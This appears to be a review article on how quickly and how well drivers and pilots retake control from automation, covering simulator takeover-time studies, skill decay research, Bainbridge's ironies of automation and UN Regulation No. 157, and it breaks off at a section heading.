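# Takeover Performance After Long Periods of Automated Driving and Flight

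## What taking over involves and why disuse might weaken it

Takeover performance is how quickly and how well a person resumes control of a car or aircraft that has been driving or flying itself. Automation does most of the routine work in both vehicles, but a person usually stays in the seat for the cases it cannot handle. That person's ability to take control successfully when needed is a standby capacity, and it gets little exercise. The better the automation, the longer the person goes without steering, braking or flying by hand. For more than forty years, psychologists and engineers have worried about whether the ability lasts through such a stretch and which parts of it weaken first.

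### Drivers and flight crews

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car needs no driver. Two of the levels in between rely on the driver as a backup. Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Gallouin, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving* that the system cannot always detect its own malfunctions or limits, so the driver has to be ready to step in without being asked. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself within set conditions, such as on a motorway. The driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car gives a signal called a takeover request. Level 3 therefore depends on a much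 stronger engineering promise, that the car will recognise every relevant limit and warn the driver in time.

An airline crew supervises three connected systems. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a path. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed. The flight management computer stores the route and calculates the targets that the other two follow. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes how such systems can together hold an altitude, fly to a point or land the aircraft without human intervention. Like a Level 2 driver, the pilots must keep monitoring, but there are two of them, they train for the job, and at cruising altitude they often have more time than a driver has. A car can often brake to a stop, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives an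 aircraft in the air as an example of a process that someone or something must stabilise because nobody can simply shut it down.

### The takeover sequence

A driver may be reading in a Level 3 car when a chime sounds because the lane ahead is closed. The driver has to notice the chime, put the book down, look up, work out that the lane ends and that a lorry is alongside, decide to brake rather than swerve, move hands and feet to the controls, brake, and then hold the car steady until its speed and position settle. In practice the steps overlap, and hands can reach the wheel well before the driver has understood anything. A pilot goes through the same sequence but looks more at instruments, and often has to work out which parts of the automation are still engaged. In a silent failure, which comes without a takeover request, the person has to notice the problem unprompted before any of the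 later steps can begin.

Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, split the handover into "sufficient" control, when the driver can physically steer and manage speed, and "full" control, when the driver also has complete situation awareness (understanding what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is about to happen). Most experiments measure the time until sufficient control. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the first steering, braking or button input.

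Researchers disagree about how to apply that definition. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that some read the relevant international standard as counting the first sign of physical readiness, such as a hand on the wheel, while others wait for the first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues prefer the second reading and give 10 percent of pedal travel as the usual threshold for braking, while Wintersberger and colleagues suggest 5 percent. A short takeover time therefore shows that the driver soon turned the wheel a couple of degrees or touched a pedal, but not whether the driver knew about the lorry.

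The time budget is the interval between the request or event and the moment at which the automation reaches its limit or the vehicle reaches the hazard. Liang and colleagues write it as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the part of the time budget left after the driver's first input, and it has to cover everything that follows, including the manoeuvre and the settling down. One analysis subtracted typical takeover times from the budgets that earlier researchers had recommended and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The underlying studies used different roads, speeds and drivers, so this is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that most of the time a person needs comes after most experiments stop timing.

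Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the person controls the vehicle after taking over. Researchers measure it by lane position, acceleration, remaining time to collision, crashes and other indicators. Liang and colleagues counted 38, with no accepted standard among them. The choice of indicator can change whether a takeover counts as good or bad. For example, a driver who brakes hard may keep an ample time to collision with the car ahead, but the takeover is still abrupt and unpleasant.

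Average takeover times also obscure the slow responders, who matter most. Most takeover times are short, but the distribution has a long tail, so a time budget set by the mean would give slow responders too little time. For the same reason, Wintersberger and colleagues ask for percentiles or maximum times instead of means.

### Standby capacity as a conditional claim

It follows from the sequence that nobody has a standby capacity pure and simple. The claim has to take a form like "given this warning, this much time and this situation, this person would succeed with some probability", or in symbols:

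P(success | warning, time budget, situation, recent history of manual control)

Gallouin and colleagues found that crash rates during takeovers depended heavily on the conditions. In their experiment, 40 people aged 20 to 43 each completed 16 short simulated motorway drives, all ending in an emergency that left an average of 4.2 seconds to act. The same people were tested in all four conditions on the same day, with roughly 160 takeovers per condition. When participants watched the road, they crashed 48 times (about 30 percent) without a takeover request and 24 times (about 15 percent) with one. When they received a request while playing a demanding word game instead of watching the road, they crashed 27 times (about 17 percent). When they received one after lying back with their eyes closed, they crashed 40 times (about 25 percent). In this experiment, a request reduced crashes more than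 watching the road did. The absolute rates mean little outside the laboratory, because the drives lasted only a few minutes, the time budgets were deliberately tight and everyone knew that an emergency was coming.

If a driver has supervised a car for a year and never needed to intervene, the clean record is good evidence about the automation but almost none about the driver's ability to take over. Even someone who has taken over 20 times without a failure could, at the 95 percent confidence level, have a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent, and that limit applies only to further takeovers of the same kind. Most real takeovers are easy. Wintersberger and colleagues point out that motorway automation involves scheduled handovers, such as the one at the exit, and a driver can manage hundreds of those without ever having to respond to a closed lane with four seconds' notice.

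### Three lengths of disuse

Disuse means time without manual control, and the word covers at least three different things.

Within a single trip, disuse lasts minutes or hours. That is too short for a driver to forget how to steer, so the steps at risk are the early ones of noticing, looking and understanding. Posture also matters, because a reclined driver has to reach further for the controls.

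Weeks of repeated automated trips mostly change what a driver expects. After forty commutes in which nothing went wrong, a driver may look up less often or wait a moment longer for the car to handle a problem, which would weaken noticing and deciding. But repetition can also help, because a driver who has answered several takeover requests knows what the chime means and which button to press. Performance therefore does not necessarily get worse over this period.

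Months or years without practice may weaken the later steps of a takeover, where the person has to recall a procedure, choose an action and carry it out with the right force and timing. People rarely go that long without any practice. Drivers who use automation on motorways still park and drive through towns by hand, and airline pilots normally fly the take-off themselves. Usually only particular tasks go unpractised, such as hand-flying at high altitude or the drill for an unusual failure.

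The three lengths are hard to separate in real events. An airline pilot who has done little hand-flying for years has usually also been monitoring for hours when something fails, so a poor recovery might come from the lack of practice or from the long monitoring. Experiments can separate the two by testing rested people after a long gap in practice, or well-practised people after a long automated drive.

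### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London, wrote mainly about operators of industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automatic system fails. She gave several reasons why a person who mostly watches will be bad at taking over.

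Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the refinements of timing and gain, which is how large a control movement a person makes for a given error. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. Bainbridge worried that an experienced operator who spends years monitoring becomes inexperienced again. Such an operator has to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or a misjudged input.

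People also retrieve knowledge from long-term memory less efficiently when they use it less often. The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in a hurry has to act on minimal information. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than average from someone whose skills have weakened through disuse. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

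She added that the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had mostly learned their trade by hand, and that the automation depended on skills their successors would never acquire. A successor's failure would look like skill decay to an observer, even though the successor had never had the skill.

If Bainbridge is right, people who have monitored for a long time should over-control after taking over, with repeated corrections, and should choose badly in unfamiliar situations even when they respond promptly. Evidence that long-term monitors handle abnormal situations as smoothly as people in daily practice would count heavily against her. Her own evidence is limited, because the contrast between smooth and oscillating control comes from studies of experienced and inexperienced operators, not from tests of operators before and after years of monitoring. The claim that experts out of practice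 control like novices is therefore an inference. The half-hour for building a picture of the situation applies to chemical plants and similar systems, and a stretch of motorway contains far less to learn. Three decades later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed case studies from three technological domains to see where the ironies persisted. Such case studies can show that a problem is recognisable, but not how large it is.

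### Out of the loop, inattentive or under-loaded

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave the best-known account of what they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Gouraud and colleagues summarise it as the loss of one or more levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. On this view, the problem can arise even when a person's skill is intact. Someone who stops controlling the system starts to process information passively instead of actively, and on taking over has to regain situation awareness before acting sensibly.

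On this explanation, the damage should appear at the looking and understanding steps, ease as the person catches up, and depend more on how passive the role was than on how long it lasted. An experiment in *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* bears on the last point. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task under five levels of automation, with the automation running for anything from none to all of the task time. The share of time under automation had little effect on situation awareness or performance compared with the level. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate levels as a remedy, because they keep the operator involved in some of the work.

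It would count against the theory if passive supervisors answered questions about the situation as well as active controllers did but still took over worse. Researchers need to ask these questions because if they infer that someone was out of the loop from a bad takeover, no result could contradict the theory. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experimental study of inattention under automation, concedes that the out-of-the-loop problem remains difficult to quantify after decades of research.

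Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. Bainbridge, citing laboratory work from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective watch on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Missed or late detections should therefore become more common with time on watch. This applies mainly to Level 2 drivers and to silent failures, because a loud takeover request would alert the person to the problem. If drivers caught a silent failure as often in the sixtieth minute as in the fifth, vigilance decrement would be a poor explanation of bad takeovers, but the out-of-the-loop account could still be correct.

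Passive fatigue is weariness from prolonged monitoring with little to do. Liang and colleagues distinguish it from drowsiness, the inclination to sleep. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy, although sustained fatigue lowers arousal and can lead to drowsiness. Unlike a lapse in vigilance, passive fatigue should slow or degrade the driver's response even after a clear warning, because the driver has fewer mental resources for working out what is happening. Playing an engaging game during the drive should prevent or delay it. In the experiment by Gallouin and colleagues, game players had fewer crashes than reclining drivers, which is consistent with this prediction. But the reclining drivers also had their eyes closed and had to reach further, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. If alert, well-warned drivers took over as well after long automated drives as after short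 ones, that would be evidence against the fatigue explanation.

People may also be able to monitor automation well but choose to do something else. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his co-workers in which people without pilot training spotted more than 70 percent of engine faults when they did the checking themselves. Detection fell substantially when automation did the checking and participants had two other tasks to perform by hand, but not when supervising the automation was their only task. This suggests that the drop had more to do with where people put their attention than with a limit on their ability to attend. It is the most plausible mechanism for weeks of repeated use, since each uneventful trip gives people a reason to direct their attention elsewhere. Gouraud and colleagues suggested that the freed attention goes to mind wandering,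 or thoughts unrelated to the task. In the later experiment in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, however, mind wandering was independent of how reliable the automation was. People's minds may wander because the task is dull, whether or not they trust the machine.

The ergonomists Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that attentional capacity shrinks to fit a light workload and cannot expand again fast enough when demand jumps. Most theories of attention instead treat capacity as roughly fixed, so that an easy task leaves plenty to spare. If Young and Stanton are right, a driver could be awake, looking at the road and aware of the hazard, and still lack the capacity to deal with it. The effect should appear after quite short periods and grow as the workload falls, and a moderate side task should reduce it. Evidence that under-loaded drivers cope with a sudden emergency as well as moderately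 loaded ones would refute the proposal. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), advises designers to avoid so much automation that the user becomes bored or under-loaded. That advice makes sense under several of these theories, so it does not help to choose between them.

### Skills that fade

Research on skill decay, the loss of a trained skill without practice, covers gaps of months to years. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. The loss grew from almost nothing just after training to 1.4 standard deviations, a very large drop, after more than a year without use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 effects from 457 reports, estimates the loss at 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People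 lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy and about 13 months when measured by speed.

Applied to takeovers, those figures suggest that a person who takes over after a long gap would respond promptly but wrongly. Takeover time would then be a poor measure of lost skill. But the rates vary a lot from skill to skill. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, the trainees kept an estimated 76 percent of their gain in speed and 68 percent of their reduction in errors after a year, much more than the averages would suggest. The second estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 25 to 92 percent.

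For takeovers, which skills fade first matters more than the average rate of decay. According to Arthur and colleagues, earlier experiments showed fairly conclusively that people retain continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, better than fixed sequences of separate steps, such as preflight checks. One possible reason is that a continuous task repeats itself as it is performed, so learners get far more practice than they need to become proficient. Continuous tasks may also form a more coherent whole in memory. Or the difference may be partly due to measurement, since a slight deviation is easier to detect in a checklist than in tracking. Arthur and colleagues' summary of confirmed influences includes whether a task is physical or cognitive and whether it emphasizes speed or accuracy, but not whether it is continuous or a fixed sequence. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill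 Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, did find greater decay for fixed-sequence tasks and for tasks with heavier cognitive demands.

A pilot out of practice should therefore forget steps in an emergency drill before losing the ability to hold the aircraft steady. Bainbridge, however, expected fine control of gain and timing to be among the skills lost early. Both could be right if control becomes less precise but stays adequate. It would count against the retention finding if hand-flying decayed as fast as recall of procedures, and against Bainbridge if pilots could still fly a demanding manoeuvre steadily after a long gap.

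The results of both meta-analyses are hard to apply to experienced drivers and pilots. Laboratory studies supplied 88 percent of the data points in Arthur and colleagues' analysis. Research on rarely used medical skills has the same gap. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that most studies of decay test novices or recent graduates, and *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found sparse data on senior physicians. According to the reviews that Arthur and colleagues draw on, continuing to practice after becoming proficient is the most important protection against forgetting, and someone who has driven for twenty years has done a great deal of it. So the monthly rates probably overstate how fast such a driver loses the ability to steer. They may be more accurate for a drill that a pilot rehearsed a few times in a simulator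 and has not practiced since.

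## Driving simulators: how long drivers need to take over

Nearly everything researchers know about takeover times comes from simulators, where a distracted driver can meet a blocked motorway lane at 120 km/h without anyone getting hurt. These experiments cover the shortest periods of disuse, the minutes or hours without manual control within one trip. They show how quickly volunteers retake control and how much that depends on the circumstances.

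### The standard experiment

Many experiments resemble the one in *Take over!*, a 2013 conference paper by Gold, Damböck and colleagues. Thirty-two BMW employees took turns in a full-size car on a moving platform, facing a projected motorway. The car drove itself at up to 120 km/h and overtook slower traffic. The experimenters told participants that the system was flawless and that they did not need to watch it unless it gave a takeover request. To keep participants' eyes off the road, the experimenters gave them a visual search task with a running score, which half did on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console.

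The takeover request, a tone and an icon on the instrument panel, came after about 14.5 minutes on average. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed a crash blocking the lane. The driver could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, though only looking would confirm that. Half the participants had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had 7. Each participant encountered the crash only once, so nobody could benefit from an earlier attempt.

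Another 17 employees drove the same road by hand. They got no warning tone, and their time budget started when the vehicle in front moved aside. Gold and colleagues dropped eight people from the analysis, four because they had noticed the scene early and four because of motion sickness or technical faults. The table gives the averages for the rest.

| Group | Drivers analysed | First braking | First steering | Peak acceleration |
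|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 s budget | 15 | 2.06 s | 2.27 s | 6.81 m/s² |
| Automated, 7 s budget | 13 | 3.10 s | 3.65 s | 5.67 m/s² |
| Manual, 5 s budget | 5 | | | 2.89 m/s² |
| Manual, 7 s budget | 8 | | | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers with the longer budget braked about a second later. Liang and colleagues list the average first input of either kind as 2.10 seconds for the 5-second group and 2.89 seconds for the 7-second group. The 7-second group therefore used about 0.8 of its two extra seconds before acting and had the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre. The manual drivers with a 5-second budget reacted faster even though no tone had alerted them, averaging 1.23 seconds, excluding one driver who moved 3.7 seconds before the crash came into view.

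The later response was also safer. At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres a second, so a driver who brakes 2.06 seconds into a 5-second budget has 98 metres left and must brake hard to stop in that distance, at a steady deceleration of about 5.7 m/s². A driver who brakes 3.10 seconds into a 7-second budget has 130 metres left and needs only about 4.3 m/s².

The automated drivers manoeuvred less well than the manual drivers. Their peak accelerations, which combine braking and swerving, were two to three times as high. Three people in the 5-second automated group came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, which caused no collisions because the experimenters had left the middle lane empty. The difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second automated groups could easily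 have been due to chance, and the 7-second group still manoeuvred more harshly than the manual drivers who had only 5 seconds.

The exact figures deserve little weight because the groups had 5 to 15 people, mostly young employees of a carmaker. Gold and colleagues' comparison with manual driving also combines the effect of not driving for a quarter of an hour with the effect of not looking at the road. The manual drivers were watching the road while the automated drivers were searching a screen, and a person who looks down at a tablet while steering by hand would be late too.

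### What 129 studies found

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used real cars. The mean of 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, was 2.72 seconds.

The individual averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Near the bottom of the range, drivers took 0.87 seconds when they only had to brake as a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. At the top, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used almost 20 seconds of it. The figure of 2.72 seconds therefore reflects the mix of tasks, warnings and hazards that experimenters chose, and is not a fixed property of drivers.

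Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the simulator, the road and the definition of a response usually stay the same while one thing changes. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences found within each study across studies.

| Comparison within a study | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
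| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Traffic instead of no traffic* | +0.49 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

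Each row is based on at most 17 studies, and the researchers weighted all studies equally, regardless of size. The large effects are still big enough to take seriously.

The contrast between a handheld device and a hands-free visual task suggests that much of the delay is physical. A driver reading on a mounted screen can look up and reach for the wheel, while a driver holding a phone has to put it down first. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which moving the arms from the task to the wheel took longer than noticing and processing the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all if an urgent takeover is possible.

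Age made no consistent difference to takeover time, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time largely measures motivation. An older driver may take over promptly out of caution, or may never get absorbed in the game.

The row about the second takeover is the most important one for drivers who seldom have to take over. Someone who does it once a year is nearly a first-timer each time. But 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the 520 averages include people who had already taken over at least once that day. The overall mean therefore probably understates how long drivers would need for an isolated takeover.

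It is less clear why the second attempt is faster. Drivers may have learned what the tone means and what to do with their hands, or they may be waiting for the next hazard. Being able to anticipate a request saves about half a second, which suggests that expectation accounts for part of the improvement. The distinction matters because drivers might remember the controls for months but would presumably no longer be on alert the next morning. The second takeovers in these comparisons came later in the same session or in a second session, so they don't show whether the improvement would last over a long gap.

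### Why drivers with more time use more of it

Every review reports an effect of the time budget on takeover time. Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 review of 25 studies, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found time budgets from 0 to 30 seconds, with a mean of 6.37 seconds, and a mean takeover time of 2.96 seconds. For the four most common budgets, drivers took 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6 and 3.04 when they had 7. Drivers with 7 seconds instead of 3 therefore used 1.9 of the four extra seconds before touching the controls.

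Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can react from how fast they see a reason to, as the psychologist Heikki Summala did for braking in ordinary traffic. The two are nearly the same when a crash is 3 seconds away, but a sensible driver with 15 seconds checks the mirrors and gets into a proper driving position before switching the automation off. The longer takeover time then includes steps that a hurried driver skips or does while already braking.

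Takeover time doesn't keep rising indefinitely as the time budget grows. In an experiment by Wu and co-workers, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, drivers given 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds took 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively to take over. Huang and Pitts found almost no difference between budgets of 4 and 7 seconds (1.75 and 1.79 seconds). Presumably drivers have only so much to check before taking the wheel. Zhang and colleagues' correlations are weak evidence of the same limit. Where the budget ran out at something other than a collision, such as the end of the lane markings, its correlation with takeover time was 0.73, but only 0.31 when they compared ranks instead of seconds. Such a gap usually means that a few extreme cases, here experiments with very long budgets, produce much of the correlation.

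This makes takeover time an awkward measure of standby capacity, because a driver who cannot respond faster and a driver who is using the time well may take equally long. Zhang and colleagues concluded that designers should not necessarily aim for short takeover times. They preferred longer-range sensors that would give drivers enough time.

### A prediction worked by hand

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 520 averages. It predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time from features of the situation. Without the terms for missing data and random variation, it reads:

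ln(mean takeover time) = 1.0620
+ 0.2850 if the automation is Level 3 or higher
− 0.2129 if the request includes a sound
− 0.1801 if the request includes a vibration
+ 0.0975 if the driver has a visual task
+ 0.2310 if the driver is holding a device
− 0.4658 if urgency is high, or − 0.2193 if it is medium
+ 0.1821 if the driver has to take other road users into account

High urgency means a time budget of 8 seconds or less, or an instruction to react as fast as possible. The commonest type of experiment combines Level 3 automation, an audible request, a visual task on a fixed screen and high urgency, with no other road users to worry about. For that combination the prediction is

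exp(1.0620 + 0.2850 − 0.2129 + 0.0975 − 0.4658) = exp(0.7658) = 2.15 seconds.

If the driver is holding the device, the sum rises by 0.2310:

exp(0.7658 + 0.2310) = exp(0.9968) = 2.71 seconds.

Effects that add on a logarithmic scale multiply the time in seconds, so a handheld device lengthens any predicted time by 26 percent. That is 0.56 seconds in this urgent case and 0.89 seconds when urgency is low, where the prediction rises from 3.43 to 4.32 seconds. With high urgency, a handheld device and other road users to consider, the prediction is 3.25 seconds.

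These predictions are for the average of a group, and even that average is imprecise. The estimated variance between studies is 0.1357 on the logarithmic scale, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.45 in either direction. If the predicted average is 2.15 seconds, two laboratories running similar experiments could get 1.5 and 3.1 seconds, and neither result would be unusual. Zhang and colleagues suspect that takeover times also depend on factors they could not include, such as driving speed, the loudness of the request and how tired the drivers were.

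### The slow drivers

The number of drivers who miss a takeover deadline depends on the spread of takeover times as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of takeover times is strongly correlated with the mean (r = 0.82), so conditions that raise the average time tend to delay the slowest drivers even more.

The illustrative calculation below assumes that individual takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with mostly short times and a long tail of slow ones, and that the standard deviation is half the mean. The second assumption is reasonable because in 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was typically 1.123 times the median. For a log-normal distribution, that ratio implies a standard deviation of about 51 percent of the mean.

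For a mean m and a standard deviation s, the distribution has the parameters

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln(m) − σ²/2,

and the share of drivers slower than t seconds is 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, σ is 0.472 and μ is 0.987. Seven seconds then lies 2.03 standard deviations above the centre on the logarithmic scale, and about 2.1 percent of drivers are slower than that.

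| Share of drivers slower than | Mean 3 s, SD 1.5 s | Mean 4 s, SD 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 41% | 65% |
| 6 s | 4.4% | 14% |
| 7 s | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Raising the average takeover time by one second more than triples the share of drivers who need more than 7 seconds and raises the share who need more than 10 seconds about fivefold. The skew also matters, because a normal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds would put only 0.4 percent of drivers beyond 7 seconds and practically nobody beyond 10.

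The upper rows of the table matter because a driver whose first input comes at the last moment has still failed to take over in time. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed at least 4 seconds after their first input to keep the collision rate below a preset limit. If that held generally, drivers with a 7-second budget would have to respond within 3 seconds, which 41 percent of the faster group would fail to do, and drivers with a 10-second budget would have to respond within 6 seconds, which 4.4 percent would fail to do.

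The real shares could be lower or higher. Drivers hurry when they see that time is short, so a group that averages 3 seconds under a generous budget would probably do better than these percentages under a tight one. But researchers often leave people who never respond out of the averages, and a curve fitted to alert volunteers doesn't account for drivers who have fallen asleep. The log-normal shape is also partly a guess, because Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted the averages of studies, and it may not fit individual drivers. They warn that their data are not suitable for estimating the likelihood of crashes or for setting a general standard for a safe time budget.

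### What later reviews add

In a review published in June 2026, Liang and colleagues examined how much time a car should give drivers to take over. Recommendations from the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, largely because of Gold and colleagues, although they still saw clear effects of automation with that much time.

Those recommendations depend heavily on which time budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the recommended budget is the longest one tested, or longer still. Researchers who compare 4 seconds with 7 and find 7 better will recommend 7, though 9 might have been better still. The average buffer of 6 seconds comes from the same table, so it reflects the budgets researchers chose to test more than the time drivers need.

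Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse, forming an upside-down U. The improvement is well supported. The decline is mostly in comfort and efficiency, since they expect safety to level off and stay high. Very early requests could still be a safety concern, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may take one for a false alarm and ignore it. They offer the curve as a sketch for testing, without fitted numbers. They also credit Zhang and colleagues with showing that longer budgets improve performance, but that meta-analysis covered only takeover time, so evidence on takeover quality has to come from experiments that measured it.

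They prefer an adaptive time budget. The car would use cameras and sensors in the wheel and pedals to estimate how long this particular driver will need, then add a suitable buffer. That makes sense given how much takeover times vary, but it only works if the car detects the problem early enough to have a choice about when to request a takeover.

A separate meta-analysis of 51 studies found, as Zhang and colleagues did, that a takeover request shortens takeover times and a longer time budget lengthens them. But each extra second of budget added only 1.8 percent, which is about a twentieth of a second for a typical driver and far less than Gold and colleagues saw. The meta-analysis also found longer takeover times for urgent requests and shorter ones in heavier traffic, while Zhang and colleagues report the opposite for both.

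Analysts may disagree about traffic because they counted different things. In their regression, Zhang and colleagues coded whether the driver had to take another road user into account when choosing what to do, which plausibly takes time. Busy traffic in general might instead keep drivers more alert. Körber and co-workers varied traffic density directly in an experiment included in Liang and colleagues' review. Young drivers without a side task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A comparison within one laboratory is better evidence than one across dozens, so traffic probably slows takeovers. Comparisons within studies are also the better evidence on urgency, and they point clearly towards faster responses when the takeover is more urgent.

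The 51-study analysis also links short takeover times with harsher acceleration, more weaving in the lane and moderately more crashes. Emergencies produce both quick responses and hard swerves, so this link does not mean that quick responses cause crashes. Takeover time also does not measure how well drivers control the car afterwards.

### The ten-second rule

Regulators have had to set a takeover time even though researchers had not agreed on one. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, a form of conditional automation for motorways and similar roads. The original 2021 version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

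Under that version, the system must keep driving after it issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation), and it must intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, switching on its hazard lights and stopping. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request starts before beginning this manoeuvre, unless it has a severe failure, in which case it may begin immediately. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before it gets there.

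Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the simulator studies. In the illustration above, 0.3 to 1.5 percent of drivers would take longer than that. They would not crash as soon as the ten seconds ran out, because the car would brake by itself. It normally aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², so stopping from 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds, and the driver can still take over during that time.

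The 10 seconds therefore differ from the time budgets that Gold and colleagues tested. In their simulator, drivers had 5 or 7 seconds to avoid a crash themselves. The UN regulation requires the system itself to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. If a system meets those requirements, a driver who responds too slowly will usually end up in a stopped car on the motorway, which is dangerous but a different risk from driving into a wreck at 120 km/h.

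The regulation also addresses two causes of slow responses, sleep and distraction. The car must monitor whether the driver is available by checking for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't detect them, it must warn the driver and then issue a takeover request. This should catch many sleeping drivers, whom the simulator averages exclude. The car must also stop showing films or games on its own screens when a takeover request begins. This requirement doesn't cover handheld phones, although handheld devices are among the distractions that slow drivers most.

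Drivers who respond quickly to a takeover request get less protection than those who respond slowly. During a request, drivers can end automated control by taking hold of the wheel if the system classes them as attentive, and looking at the road ahead is enough for that. A driver who does both after 2 seconds is then in control of the car, even if they have not noticed a lorry in the next lane. The remaining 8 seconds help only drivers who use them to look around before taking the wheel.

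The rule may change. The United Nations treaty record lists further amendments up to January 2026. One supplement, adopted in 2025, covers lane changes and the system's state after an engine start, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs also lists a *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), which would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

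### How long the car had been driving

The averages from the 129 studies cannot show whether drivers take over more slowly the longer they go without driving. Zhang and colleagues thought the duration of automated driving was likely to affect takeover times and wanted to include it in their analysis, but too many papers did not report it. They left out drowsiness for the same reason.

The usual designs would have made any effect of the length of the automated drive hard to see in any case. Gold and colleagues' participants had all gone about 15 minutes without controlling the car. In experiments with repeated takeovers, each request interrupts the automated drive and gives the driver some practice, so the total length of the session is a poor measure of how long the driver had gone without steering. An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds could come from drivers whose responses slow steadily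 over the first hour or from drivers whose responses don't slow at all. Distinguishing the two requires experiments that deliberately vary the length of the drive.

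## Driving simulators: how well people drive after taking over

A driver can respond promptly to a takeover request and still fail to regain control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes an earlier simulator experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake pedal, which counts as taking over by the usual definition, but did nothing else to prevent a collision.

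The steering angle that counts as a first input also varies widely between studies. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* and found thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees. Turning the wheel a quarter of a degree isn't enough to regain control of a car, so researchers also have to measure the driving that follows.

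### Measures of control

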